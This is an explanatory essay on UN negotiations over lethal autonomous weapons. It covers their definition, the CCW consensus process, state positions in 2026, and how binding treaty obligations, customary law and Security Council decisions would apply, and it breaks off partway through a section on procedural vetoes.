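# A binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons compared with regulation by consensus, and what is at stake for the UN

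## Autonomous weapons and the forums that discuss them

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Governments have discussed them at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and most now say they want a treaty on them. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. In November 2026 the talks ended with two more years of work planned on a text that may or may not be binding.

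Governments disagree about what the rules should contain and whether those rules should be legally binding. A ban, or prohibition, forbids a weapon or a use of it outright, while regulation permits the weapon under conditions, such as limits on where and for how long it may operate. Either kind of rule can be binding, which means it creates a legal duty for the states that have accepted it, whether or not anyone can enforce that duty. Either can also appear in a political declaration, which creates no legal duty. Diplomats who want to leave legal force undecided use the neutral word "instrument" for an agreed text.

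### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, since a footstep or a wheel sets it off without anyone ordering the explosion.

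One example of an autonomous weapon is a warship's automatic missile defence, a radar-guided gun that tracks incoming missiles and fires on them faster than a crew could react. In automatic mode nobody approves the individual bursts, so the gun is autonomous, and the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon. A sailor usually watches the system and can halt it, but the gun doesn't need the sailor's order to fire. The fact that it shoots at missiles also makes little difference. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks that delegations later revised, did not exclude a system from its description of lethal autonomous weapons merely because the system could be used against objects without loss of life.

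A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it dives onto a target. It is autonomous if it searches for anything with, for example, the radar emissions of an air-defence battery and dives on the first match. The ICRC leaves out systems whose autonomy lies solely in navigation or in following a target that a person has already picked. A munition that only locks on and steers towards a particular vehicle chosen by an operator is therefore not autonomous in this sense, even though its airframe can be identical.

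A drone whose operator confirms each strike falls outside the ICRC's definition, even if software found the target and suggested the attack. The ICRC excludes such "decision support" software, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has read the Geneva draft as excluding it too. Some participants object that targeting software raises much the same legal and humanitarian concerns as autonomous weapons, and SIPRI cites Israel's reported use of it in Gaza as an example.

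The working description that the Geneva delegations agreed on in September 2026 complicates the drone case. As late as early 2025, governments had no agreed definition, as Alexander Kmentt, who directs disarmament policy at Austria's foreign ministry, pointed out in a personal capacity in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Taken literally, this would cover a drone with a switchable automatic mode even when its operator confirms every shot, but not a drone that cannot fire without confirmation.

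In den Bosch also clarified how specifically a human must choose the target. Planners who send a weapon against a particular enemy formation have determined the group of targets themselves. If they specify only a class of objects and the weapon finds its own targets within that class, the description still covers the weapon.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already covers these weapons. The states in the Geneva talks reaffirmed this in 2019, and Russia, which sees no need for new rules, accepts it too. Three of the law's duties are at issue. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilian objects or civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and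 direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Autonomy changes when somebody makes these judgements. A person using a rifle or a guided bomb judges a known target shortly before the strike, but a commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge when activating it. In the ICRC's view, the commander must be able to conclude at that point that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is manageable for a gun at sea that fires only on objects moving like missiles. It is harder when the targets are trucks, since a truck may be a military objective one day and carry civilian goods the next. It is harder still when the targets are people, who can surrender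 or be wounded between activation and strike.

Most current uses of autonomous weapons are manageable. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the obvious exception. The ICRC also sees militaries loosening their limits on where they may use such weapons and against what targets, and this is a large part of its case for new rules.

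### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, or states bound by it. CCW documents call them "High Contracting Parties". The CCW is a framework treaty, which means the convention itself contains general clauses on matters like scope and amendment, while its protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. Each protocol is a binding agreement that parties accept or decline separately. Protocol IV, for example, prohibits blinding laser weapons. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol.

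The parties meet every year to review business and assign work. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the November 2025 meeting lasted only 31 minutes, with no general debate, and delegations used it to set the following year's dates. The parties also hold a Review Conference, normally every five years, to examine the whole treaty and set its future work. The seventh took place in November 2026. One of its two main committees dealt with proposals for new protocols and with autonomous weapons.

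The detailed work falls to the Group of Governmental Experts, here called the expert group. Its members are state delegations rather than independent specialists, and it too works by consensus. Non-party states, the ICRC and campaigners may attend and speak. The group carries out the tasks the parties give it and reports back, but it cannot open negotiations. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) dates its most recent task to November 2023, when the parties asked it to agree on the possible contents, or "elements", of an instrument and to leave open whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days on this over three years. In September 2026 it adopted a report containing the elements and recommended that the Review Conference endorse them.

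### The General Assembly and its First Committee

The UN General Assembly in New York has 193 member states with one vote each. Disarmament resolutions start in its First Committee, where the same 193 states debate and vote on drafts before the Assembly takes them up in plenary. SIPRI notes that the Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single state can block a resolution. However, these resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

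General Assembly resolutions can still lead to further work on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on them, and in 2024 it called for consultations open to all members. The Assembly also has a wider remit than the CCW, where discussion has kept largely to humanitarian law. In the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution of 1 December 2025, member states affirmed that human rights law also applies to these weapons, which matters for uses outside war, such as policing and border control. The following autumn's draft drew similar support to earlier ones, judging by *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty.

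### The two-part proposal

Most treaty supporters favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the ICRC's version, the ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Its main example is a system that keeps changing its behaviour through machine learning after activation. The ban would also cover any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be permitted within limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation. Users could operate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a human supervisor would have to be able to intervene and switch them off.

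Under these rules, navies could keep using the ship's gun from the earlier examples, on conditions they largely observe already. A loitering munition that targets radars would remain legal if its users confined it to a limited area without civilians, but it would be illegal if it had a target profile for human beings. The rules would not cover a drone that cannot fire without its operator's confirmation.

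Versions of the proposal differ on whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The December 2025 draft from the expert group also combined bans with restrictions, but it banned only weapons and uses that violate existing humanitarian law, and had no specific provision on weapons that target people. Kmentt had found the same weakness in a draft a year earlier. A rule against weapons that cannot comply with the law mostly restates the law, though it may clarify how the law applies. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change more, because it would outlaw something that existing law arguably allows in some circumstances.

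The outline is less contentious than its contents. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the Review Conference, said afterwards that the coming work should establish "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states may keep under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

### Where governments stood in late 2026

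The number of supporting states depends on what is treated as support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a monitoring project linked to the treaty campaign, reports that 130 states have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. By September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had backed negotiations on the basis of the expert group's text, though some had not said that the result should be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was published during the Review Conference, but the legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or merely open to negotiating one. All these tallies come from advocates, but they leave little doubt that a majority of CCW parties wanted to start negotiating.

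Seven states led the call for a binding protocol at the conference, according to Jurist: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Kmentt lists all of them except Panama as sponsors of the General Assembly's 2024 draft resolution. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an unofficial, software-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, where several governments had set out their aims. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Panama wanted a protocol with both prohibitions and regulations. If the parties only renewed the old mandate, it proposed limiting the expert group's meetings to five days at most. Brazil, speaking that month for 47 countries, called the group's text a sufficient basis for negotiations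 within the CCW.

The ICRC, which has no vote, also wants binding rules. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

France told the September meeting that the next mandate could be one for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany had joined France, Belgium and Singapore in a working paper on the way forward. Panama cited that paper for the option of using Article 8 of the CCW, which covers amendments and new protocols. In its statement, Britain asked for a new mandate that builds on the expert group's results and commands broad support. It neither requested nor ruled out a binding treaty.

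China said it supports the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. India wanted the conference to endorse the agreed elements and give the group enough time to deliberate further. It also opposed creating parallel sets of rules in other forums and stigmatising the technology. Concern about moving the talks elsewhere extends beyond states that are reluctant to agree a treaty. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same statement, cautioned against taking the subject outside the CCW.

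The United States asked in September for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Jurist reports that at the Review Conference it favoured voluntary, non-binding norms over treaty prohibitions. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel alongside the United States and Russia as an opponent of a stronger outcome. Israel's own remarks in the expert group dealt with scope. Its delegate welcomed the addition of the words "with lethal force" to the description of the weapons, according to a United Nations transcript of the final session.

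Turkey said that the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to decide for itself the form of human control over these weapons.

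## What a binding treaty requires, and which states it binds

After the Review Conference, Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, accurately reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate "a legally binding ban", but the phrase combines choices that governments make separately. A binding ban is also not the opposite of regulation by consensus, though commentators often describe the Geneva dispute as a choice between the two.

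### Four separate questions

Weapons rules differ in whether they contain a ban, restrictions or both, whether they are binding or voluntary, whether states adopted them by consensus or by vote, and which states they cover. These features can vary independently, as some existing texts show. Two of these texts are CCW protocols that appear in the ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a guide for governments thinking of joining the convention.

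| Text | Content | Force | Adoption | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Ban | Binding | Consensus | States that accept the protocol |
| CCW protocol on mines and booby traps, as amended (1996) | Mostly restrictions | Binding | Consensus | States that accept the protocol |
| Final report of the UN working group on cybersecurity (2025) | Recommendations | Non-binding | Consensus | All UN members |
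| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | Recommendations | Non-binding | Vote | All UN members |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Bans and compulsory national controls | Binding | Vote of 15 states | All UN members |

A consensus forum can therefore produce a binding ban, and the CCW has done so. Voting does not guarantee a legally binding result. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN's disarmament office (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), reports that the First Committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its 2025 session. The resulting resolutions are only recommendations.

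Most supporters favour a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. A ship's missile defence would fall under the restrictions, so the "binding ban" would legally regulate it rather than prohibit it.

In November 2026, the CCW parties separated the question of what the provisions should say from whether they should be legally binding. Jurist reports that the expert group will draft the provisions first and only then recommend a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Delegations can therefore negotiate the wording for two years without conceding anything on whether it will be binding, although some will surely accept stricter wording if they expect it to stay voluntary.

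### From an agreed text to a legal duty

A treaty adopted at the UN binds only the states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules. Article 26 obliges the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State", meaning a state that is not a party, without that state's consent. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the convention as a codification of existing unwritten law that arguably applies to every state.

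The first step is adoption, which settles a treaty's wording but obliges no state to join. Article 9 requires the consent of all the states drafting the text, but an international conference can adopt a treaty by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a state may join the consensus on a treaty's wording and later stay out of the treaty. An opponent of binding rules on autonomous weapons could therefore allow a protocol to pass and never accept it.

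Signature usually signals an intention to join, and it also has a modest legal effect. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A government that signed a ban on autonomous weapons and then began mass-producing them for export would find it hard to argue that it had complied.

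Ratification is a state's formal consent to the treaty's obligations. Many governments need their parliament's approval first, which can take years. States that did not sign can usually accede instead, with the same result. Under Article 4 of the CCW, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two of the protocols and may add others at any time. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind each of the 128 existing parties only after that party notified the UN Secretary-General of its acceptance.

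Under Article 5 of the CCW, a protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to be bound by it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore take effect for 20 states while the other 108 CCW parties had no obligations under it. For each state that joins later, the protocol takes effect six months after that state consents. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that states can become bound many years apart. The CCW parties agreed in 2001 to extend several protocols, including the one on blinding lasers, to civil wars. Australia ratified this amendment in December 2002, and it took effect there in May 2004. Afghanistan acceded in August 2017, and the amendment took effect there in February 2018, almost fourteen years after it did in Australia.

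States can also adjust their obligations when they join a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies particular provisions for that state. A government might accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but reserve the right to keep automatic guns along one border. The Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty rules it out or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties then gain the same latitude towards the reserving state. The CCW has no article on reservations, so drafters of a protocol who wanted to prevent such exceptions would have to include one.

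Under Article 9 of the CCW, a party can withdraw from a protocol by giving one year's notice. If that party is in an armed conflict when the year ends, its obligations continue until the conflict or occupation is over, so a government could not leave the protocol mid-war in order to use the weapon in that war. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention does not allow parties to leave unless they intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

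### How treaty rules can become customary law

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty's rule to bind states that have not joined the treaty if the rule becomes customary international law, which is unwritten and in principle applies to all states. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out the test. There must be a general practice among states, and they must follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it. Rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state does not meet the test because states do it out of habit. Calls for a ban from a hundred governments would not be enough to create a customary ban either, because there must also be a general practice.

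State practice under a prohibition consists mostly of abstaining, and it is hard to tell why a state abstains. If a country has never fielded an autonomous anti-personnel weapon because it cannot build one, its abstention is not evidence of its view of the law. Abstention by a country that could build one but holds back as a matter of policy may not help establish a rule either, since the Commission notes that a government can cancel the effect of its own practice by declaring that no such rule exists.

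When states refrain from using a weapon because a treaty they have joined forbids it, their restraint does not by itself show that they believe the law forbids it to all states. States that follow the treaty's rule without joining provide better evidence, but fewer of them remain as more states join. Parties can still provide evidence by declaring that the ban applies to all states, or by observing it towards non-parties when the treaty does not require them to.

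The practice must be widespread, representative and close to uniform, though it need not be universal. It has no fixed minimum duration, but the Commission rejects "instant custom". Occasional violations need not destroy a rule, particularly if the violator denies them or pleads an exception within the rule. If states know about a practice that affects them and could be expected to protest, their silence over time may be evidence that they accept it as lawful.

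Lawyers disagree about which states' practice is essential to forming customary law. In a 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the practice must include that of states "whose interests were specially affected". *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018) sets out the orthodox reading, under which a new customary rule requires these states' acceptance, though their acceptance alone is not enough. If the specially affected states are those that make and use autonomous weapons, a few military powers could stop a ban from becoming customary law.

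Critics of that reading object that a state can be powerful without being specially affected. The Commission cautions that the term "specially affected" does not refer to the relative power of states. *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018) finds that neither the court nor scholars had developed the doctrine systematically, and concludes that a coherent version would give countries of the Global South significant power over the formation of custom. TWAILR's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, from a journal of Third World approaches to international law, argues that which states count should depend on the rule in question. For autonomous weapons, they would include countries where armies are likely to use them.

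The critics argue persuasively that other states belong in the category, but their argument does not seem to remove the main users of autonomous weapons from it. The Commission's description covers the states "particularly involved in the relevant activity", which for a rule about using autonomous weapons must include the states that use them. Widening the category gives more states a say, but a ban still cannot become custom if every leading military consistently acts against it.

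Even if a customary ban did form, some states could stay outside it. Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* summarises the persistent objector rule, under which a customary rule does not bind a state that objected while it was forming. The objection must be clear, known to other states and consistently maintained, and it exempts only the objector. Russia's statements in Geneva that it sees no case for new restrictions go part of the way towards such an objection. Opposing a treaty is not quite the same as denying that a customary rule applies, but a government can add that denial in one carefully worded statement.

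### Security Council decisions

The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members at once. It did so in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. All states must refuse support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that seek these weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring or using them, and must control related materials and exports, with criminal or civil penalties for breaking the export rules. The resolution already applies to some autonomous weapons, because it covers "unmanned systems" specially designed to deliver these weapons, such as a self-guiding drone built to spray nerve agent.

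No state had to sign or ratify the Security Council's measures. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, explain that the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which concerns threats to peace. Decisions under that chapter bind every UN member and override its other international obligations. The Council reached agreement within months, whereas a treaty could have taken years.

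That shortcut made some governments uneasy. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count only one earlier occasion, after the attacks of September 2001, when the Council had used these powers to impose such sweeping general rules. India complained that the 15-member Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" on behalf of all other states. Some states would have preferred a treaty negotiated by all UN members. Several also worried that invoking Chapter VII might authorize force against states that did not comply, and Britain had to assure them that enforcement would require a new Council decision.

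Resolution 1540 is a limited model for regulating autonomous weapons. It mainly restrains non-state actors, and its fifth paragraph leaves states' rights under existing weapons treaties unchanged, so the nuclear powers gave up none of their arsenals. A similar resolution could plausibly help keep autonomous weapons from armed groups, but this precedent gives little reason to expect that it would limit national armies.

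The other weakness is the veto, which lets any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) block a resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, these five debated an American draft for months before opening the discussion to the Council's ten elected members. A resolution restricting states' own autonomous weapons could pass only if Russia and the United States, which both oppose binding rules, chose not to veto it.

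### What binding force adds to a guideline

A state that ignores a voluntary guideline can expect criticism, but breaking a treaty is also a legal wrong against the other parties. The law of state responsibility obliges the state at fault to stop and to make good the harm, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using its domestic law as an excuse. Parties may normally respond to a serious breach by suspending the treaty, but Article 60 makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. A ban on weapons that target people would probably qualify, in which case one party's breach would not free the others to field the same weapons.

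Treaties can also require governments to change their own laws, and drafters can model such a clause on Resolution 1540. An engineer or an arms exporter could then face prosecution in a national court for conduct that a diplomatic guideline would only discourage. The CCW's 1980 text has no article on criminal penalties, inspections or the settlement of disputes, so a protocol would have to add them. Enforcement is less likely in international courts than in national ones, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction.

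A binding treaty is also harder to leave. A CCW party must give formal notice and wait at least a year, while a state can abandon a non-binding text in a speech. In July 2025, after the UN working group on cybersecurity adopted its final report by consensus, the United States dissociated itself from four of the report's paragraphs in a single statement, which Ebo and Prizeman reproduce.

Supporters of voluntary rules reply that governments can agree on them sooner and often follow them anyway. No parliament has to ratify a code of conduct, and a defence ministry unsure how the technology will develop may accept guidance that it would refuse as law. It can then put that guidance into its own orders and manuals, which its soldiers must obey.

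Export controls on missile and nuclear technology give this argument some support. When Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst wrote in 2004, fewer than 40 states took part in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit the spread of missiles in which members applied a common policy to a shared list of equipment. The 40 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group likewise followed voluntary guidelines on nuclear exports. Governments can adopt such rules voluntarily and still make them compulsory for companies that need an export licence. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is fully binding, but by 2004 its parties had failed to agree on how to verify compliance.

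These arrangements were also small and selective. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological equipment, had just over 30 members, and North Korea, Iran, Syria and Israel were not among them. More than 110 states joined a voluntary code on ballistic missiles, but it involved "modest commitments". During the debate on Resolution 1540, Pakistan objected that lists drawn up by closed groups could not be automatically imposed on states outside them.

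Voluntary rules can also be slow to agree. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Human Rights Watch complained that the CCW, in the ninth year of the Geneva talks, had failed to produce even voluntary commitments on autonomous weapons. The export groups probably move quickly more because their members are few and like-minded than because their rules lack legal force. If so, making a text voluntary will not by itself secure agreement in a negotiation where Russia and Austria must both consent. The real advantage of a voluntary text, and also its main defect, is that a government can accept it without giving up much freedom to change its mind.

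### A ban with 120 parties

Suppose a treaty is in force with 120 parties, an optimistic number given that campaigners count 98 states as supportive or open. The treaty forbids autonomous weapons that target people and allows others under conditions. Belgium has ratified it, but Russia, the United States and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it.

Belgium owes its duties to the other 119 parties. It may not use the forbidden weapons, and it must give them up if the treaty also bans production and possession. It must keep its remaining autonomous weapons within the agreed conditions and pass any laws the treaty requires. If it breaches any of these duties, any other party can demand that it comply.

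Whether Belgium must also refrain from using a banned weapon against a state outside the treaty depends on the treaty's form and terms. A free-standing treaty can forbid a weapon in all circumstances, whoever the enemy is. A CCW protocol is weaker by default. Under Article 7 of the CCW, when one side in a conflict has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound "in their mutual relations". They are bound towards an outsider only if it accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the UN Secretary-General. On a natural reading, a CCW protocol would not stop Belgium from using the forbidden weapon against Russian troops unless Russia had taken those steps, though the ordinary laws of war would still apply to the attack. Supporters who want a ban that holds against every enemy would need to write that into the protocol or choose another kind of treaty.

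The three states outside the treaty have no obligations under it. If an American loitering munition finds and kills enemy soldiers by itself, and the attack otherwise complies with the laws of war, the United States has broken no rule. If the munition strikes indiscriminately and kills civilians, the United States is responsible under humanitarian law, as it would be without the treaty. If the United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it, it would have a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it could end that duty by announcing that it would not join.

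Customary international law is unlikely to change the three outsiders' position soon. If all 120 parties are UN members, 73 members remain outside the treaty, and the most useful evidence of a customary ban would have to come largely from those 73. The three outsiders are all significant military users or producers, so the orthodox view would give their practice special weight. They could also keep objecting and claim exemption from any rule that emerged.

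The two sets of obligations meet in joint operations. If a Belgian battalion serves in an American-led coalition, its soldiers may not activate the forbidden weapon, but the Americans beside them may. Much ordinary military cooperation falls between those two clear cases. A Belgian officer might share surveillance of the area where an American unit is about to release the weapon, or a Belgian tanker might refuel the aircraft carrying it. The general law on complicity does not settle these cases, because it applies when the assisted state is committing a legal wrong, and the United States never agreed to give up the weapon.

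The treaty therefore has to provide the answer. A broad ban on assistance might force Belgium to withhold the surveillance and the fuel. If the treaty doesn't address assistance, Belgium could probably provide both. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (ICRC edition) addresses the problem in Article 21, on relations with states outside the treaty. It lets parties join military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. Parties may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request them when they alone choose the munition. Under a similar clause, a Belgian unit in trouble could call for American air support, but it could not request a banned weapon if the choice were exclusively its own. If it left the choice to the American commander, the request would arguably be lawful, even if the Belgians expected the commander to use a banned weapon.

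## How consensus works and when it amounts to a veto

Negotiators would have to adopt a text before any state could join such a treaty, and in the CCW any one of the 128 parties can block adoption by objecting. Many other UN bodies also prefer consensus, but a single member's objection can't block their decisions.

### What consensus means

Diplomats usually cite the definition of consensus in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 161, which covers decisions about deep-sea mining, defines it as "the absence of any formal objection". Ebo and Prizeman cite this definition for disarmament too, and add that asking for a vote counts as objecting. A chair normally establishes consensus by asking a question and treating silence as assent, even from delegations that are unhappy with the decision. At a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript,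 the chair asked, "May I take it that the Preparatory Committee wishes to proceed accordingly?" and then announced that the matter was decided.

Consensus differs from unanimity. A decision is unanimous if states vote and none votes against it, even if some abstain. In 2018 a UN conference on the illegal trade in small arms adopted its outcome by 98 votes to none, after two states had opposed paragraphs on ammunition in separate votes. Ebo and Prizeman note that the final vote was unanimous but the outcome was not a consensus in the strict sense. More often, a text passes by consensus although several delegations dislike parts of it.

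In a majority vote, a proposal can pass even if some states oppose it. The General Assembly's committees count only votes for and against, so abstentions do not affect the result.

Many bodies seek consensus first and vote if that fails. At review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the president can put off a disputed decision for 48 hours and then call a vote. To pass, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the states present and voting, and those supporters must make up more than half of the states taking part in the conference. Under the rules for meetings of the cluster munitions treaty, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the parties are to "make every effort to reach general agreement" but can also vote.

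In most UN bodies, a state that objects to consensus triggers a vote, which it may well lose. In a 1987 opinion collected by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2007), UN lawyers advised that delegations may always request a vote, except in the "rare cases where decision-making is formally limited to consensus". In those cases, one state's objection blocks the decision, so consensus amounts to a veto.

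A voting rule can influence a negotiation even if nobody uses it. In *The False Binary*, a study of NPT conferences, Hartwell and Spilman (2026) describe how the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 without a vote, on the ground that a majority already supported doing so. Opponents could have insisted on a vote, but it would only have confirmed that they were in the minority.

### Joining a text while rejecting parts of it

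States can allow a text to be adopted by consensus and still express reservations about it. The mildest way is to explain their position. In 2013 France and Britain joined the consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development but questioned its claim that the two subjects have a "symbiotic relationship". A delegation may also attach its own reading of a text. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey did this in the expert group in September 2026, when it said it was ready to join consensus based on an understanding of the text that it stated.

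A state can go further and dissociate itself from a text, letting it pass but declaring that it does not consider itself bound by some or all of it. The United States did this with four paragraphs of the 2025 cybersecurity report. Russia rejected an entire set of voluntary guidelines on managing ammunition, and told a meeting in June 2025 that it "does not intend to comply with its provisions". Russia had first wanted the working group's procedural report to record that there was no consensus on the guidelines. Other states resisted, and after long negotiations the report recorded that the group had acted "without a vote" rather than "by consensus".

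UN diplomats reuse "agreed language" from consensus texts in later documents without negotiating it again, but Ebo and Prizeman find that diplomats are less likely to accept language from which a state has dissociated itself. They also warn that dissociation encourages an "à la carte" approach, in which governments pick the commitments they like.

Dissociation matters more for voluntary rules than for treaties. A state that lets a treaty text pass has no duties under it until it ratifies, so it has little need to dissociate. With a political declaration on autonomous weapons, a state's statement at adoption may be the only record of what it accepted. A military power could let the whole text pass but dissociate from the paragraph on weapons that target people. The declaration's supporters would then have a consensus document without that power's commitment on the issue they care about most.

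### Whether the CCW requires consensus

Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, concluded in a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011) that a new CCW protocol needs consensus, although he noted that neither the convention's article on new protocols nor its conference rules contain the word. Rule 34 of the conference rules refers back to Article 8 of the convention, under which a conference adopts new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980.

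Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, reads the same history differently. The delegates of 1980 did not vote on the convention because they could not agree on how to vote. According to Rosert, the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that this failure to agree had set no rule for the future and that CCW conferences could choose another procedure. Caughley's history partly supports this. States that disliked a strict consensus rule went along with it in 1980 because little in the text remained in dispute, but they reserved their position on the principle.

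Consensus in the CCW is mainly a practice. Its basis in the treaty is disputed for adopting a protocol and very weak for smaller decisions, such as which of two drafts to negotiate from. Caughley thought that requiring consensus for every amendment to a chair's draft would be "unworkable if not unfair". However, the parties wrote a consensus requirement into the expert group's mandate, under which the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

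If Rosert is right, changing the consensus practice would not require amending the treaty. Each Review Conference adopts its own rules of procedure, and the 2016 conference suspended one rule when adopting them, according to its final report (United Nations (2016) document CCW/CONF.V/10). A future conference could add a rule that allows a vote when consensus fails. Rosert proposes a threshold of two thirds of the CCW's members for such votes, and argues that a majority could adopt the new rule because the change is procedural.

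That last step is the weak one, because Rosert relies on the quorum rule, and a quorum is normally the number of states that must be present, not the number that must agree. In practice the parties also adopt their rules by consensus, so an opponent of voting could object to the new rule. A bold president might declare that a majority is enough. Under Rule 20 a president's ruling stands unless the conference overrules it, so the objectors would have to get it overruled. But they could also walk out or refuse to recognise anything the conference then adopted.

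Even a successful reform might not have produced negotiations in 2026. A two-thirds majority of all 128 parties is 86. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, one more than a simple majority, and by September there were 70. If the rule counted only votes for or against, 70 would be enough as long as no more than 105 parties voted. Some undeclared governments would surely have voted yes, so these counts are minimums, but supporters could not have been sure of winning.

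### Where one objection can stop the work

A CCW party can object at several points before the final text, as well as to the text itself. The parties must first agree on an agenda, and a state that keeps a subject off the agenda never has to defend its position on it. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, Acheson (2022) describes how Russia and Israel repeatedly rejected even modest proposals to discuss the protocol on incendiary weapons.

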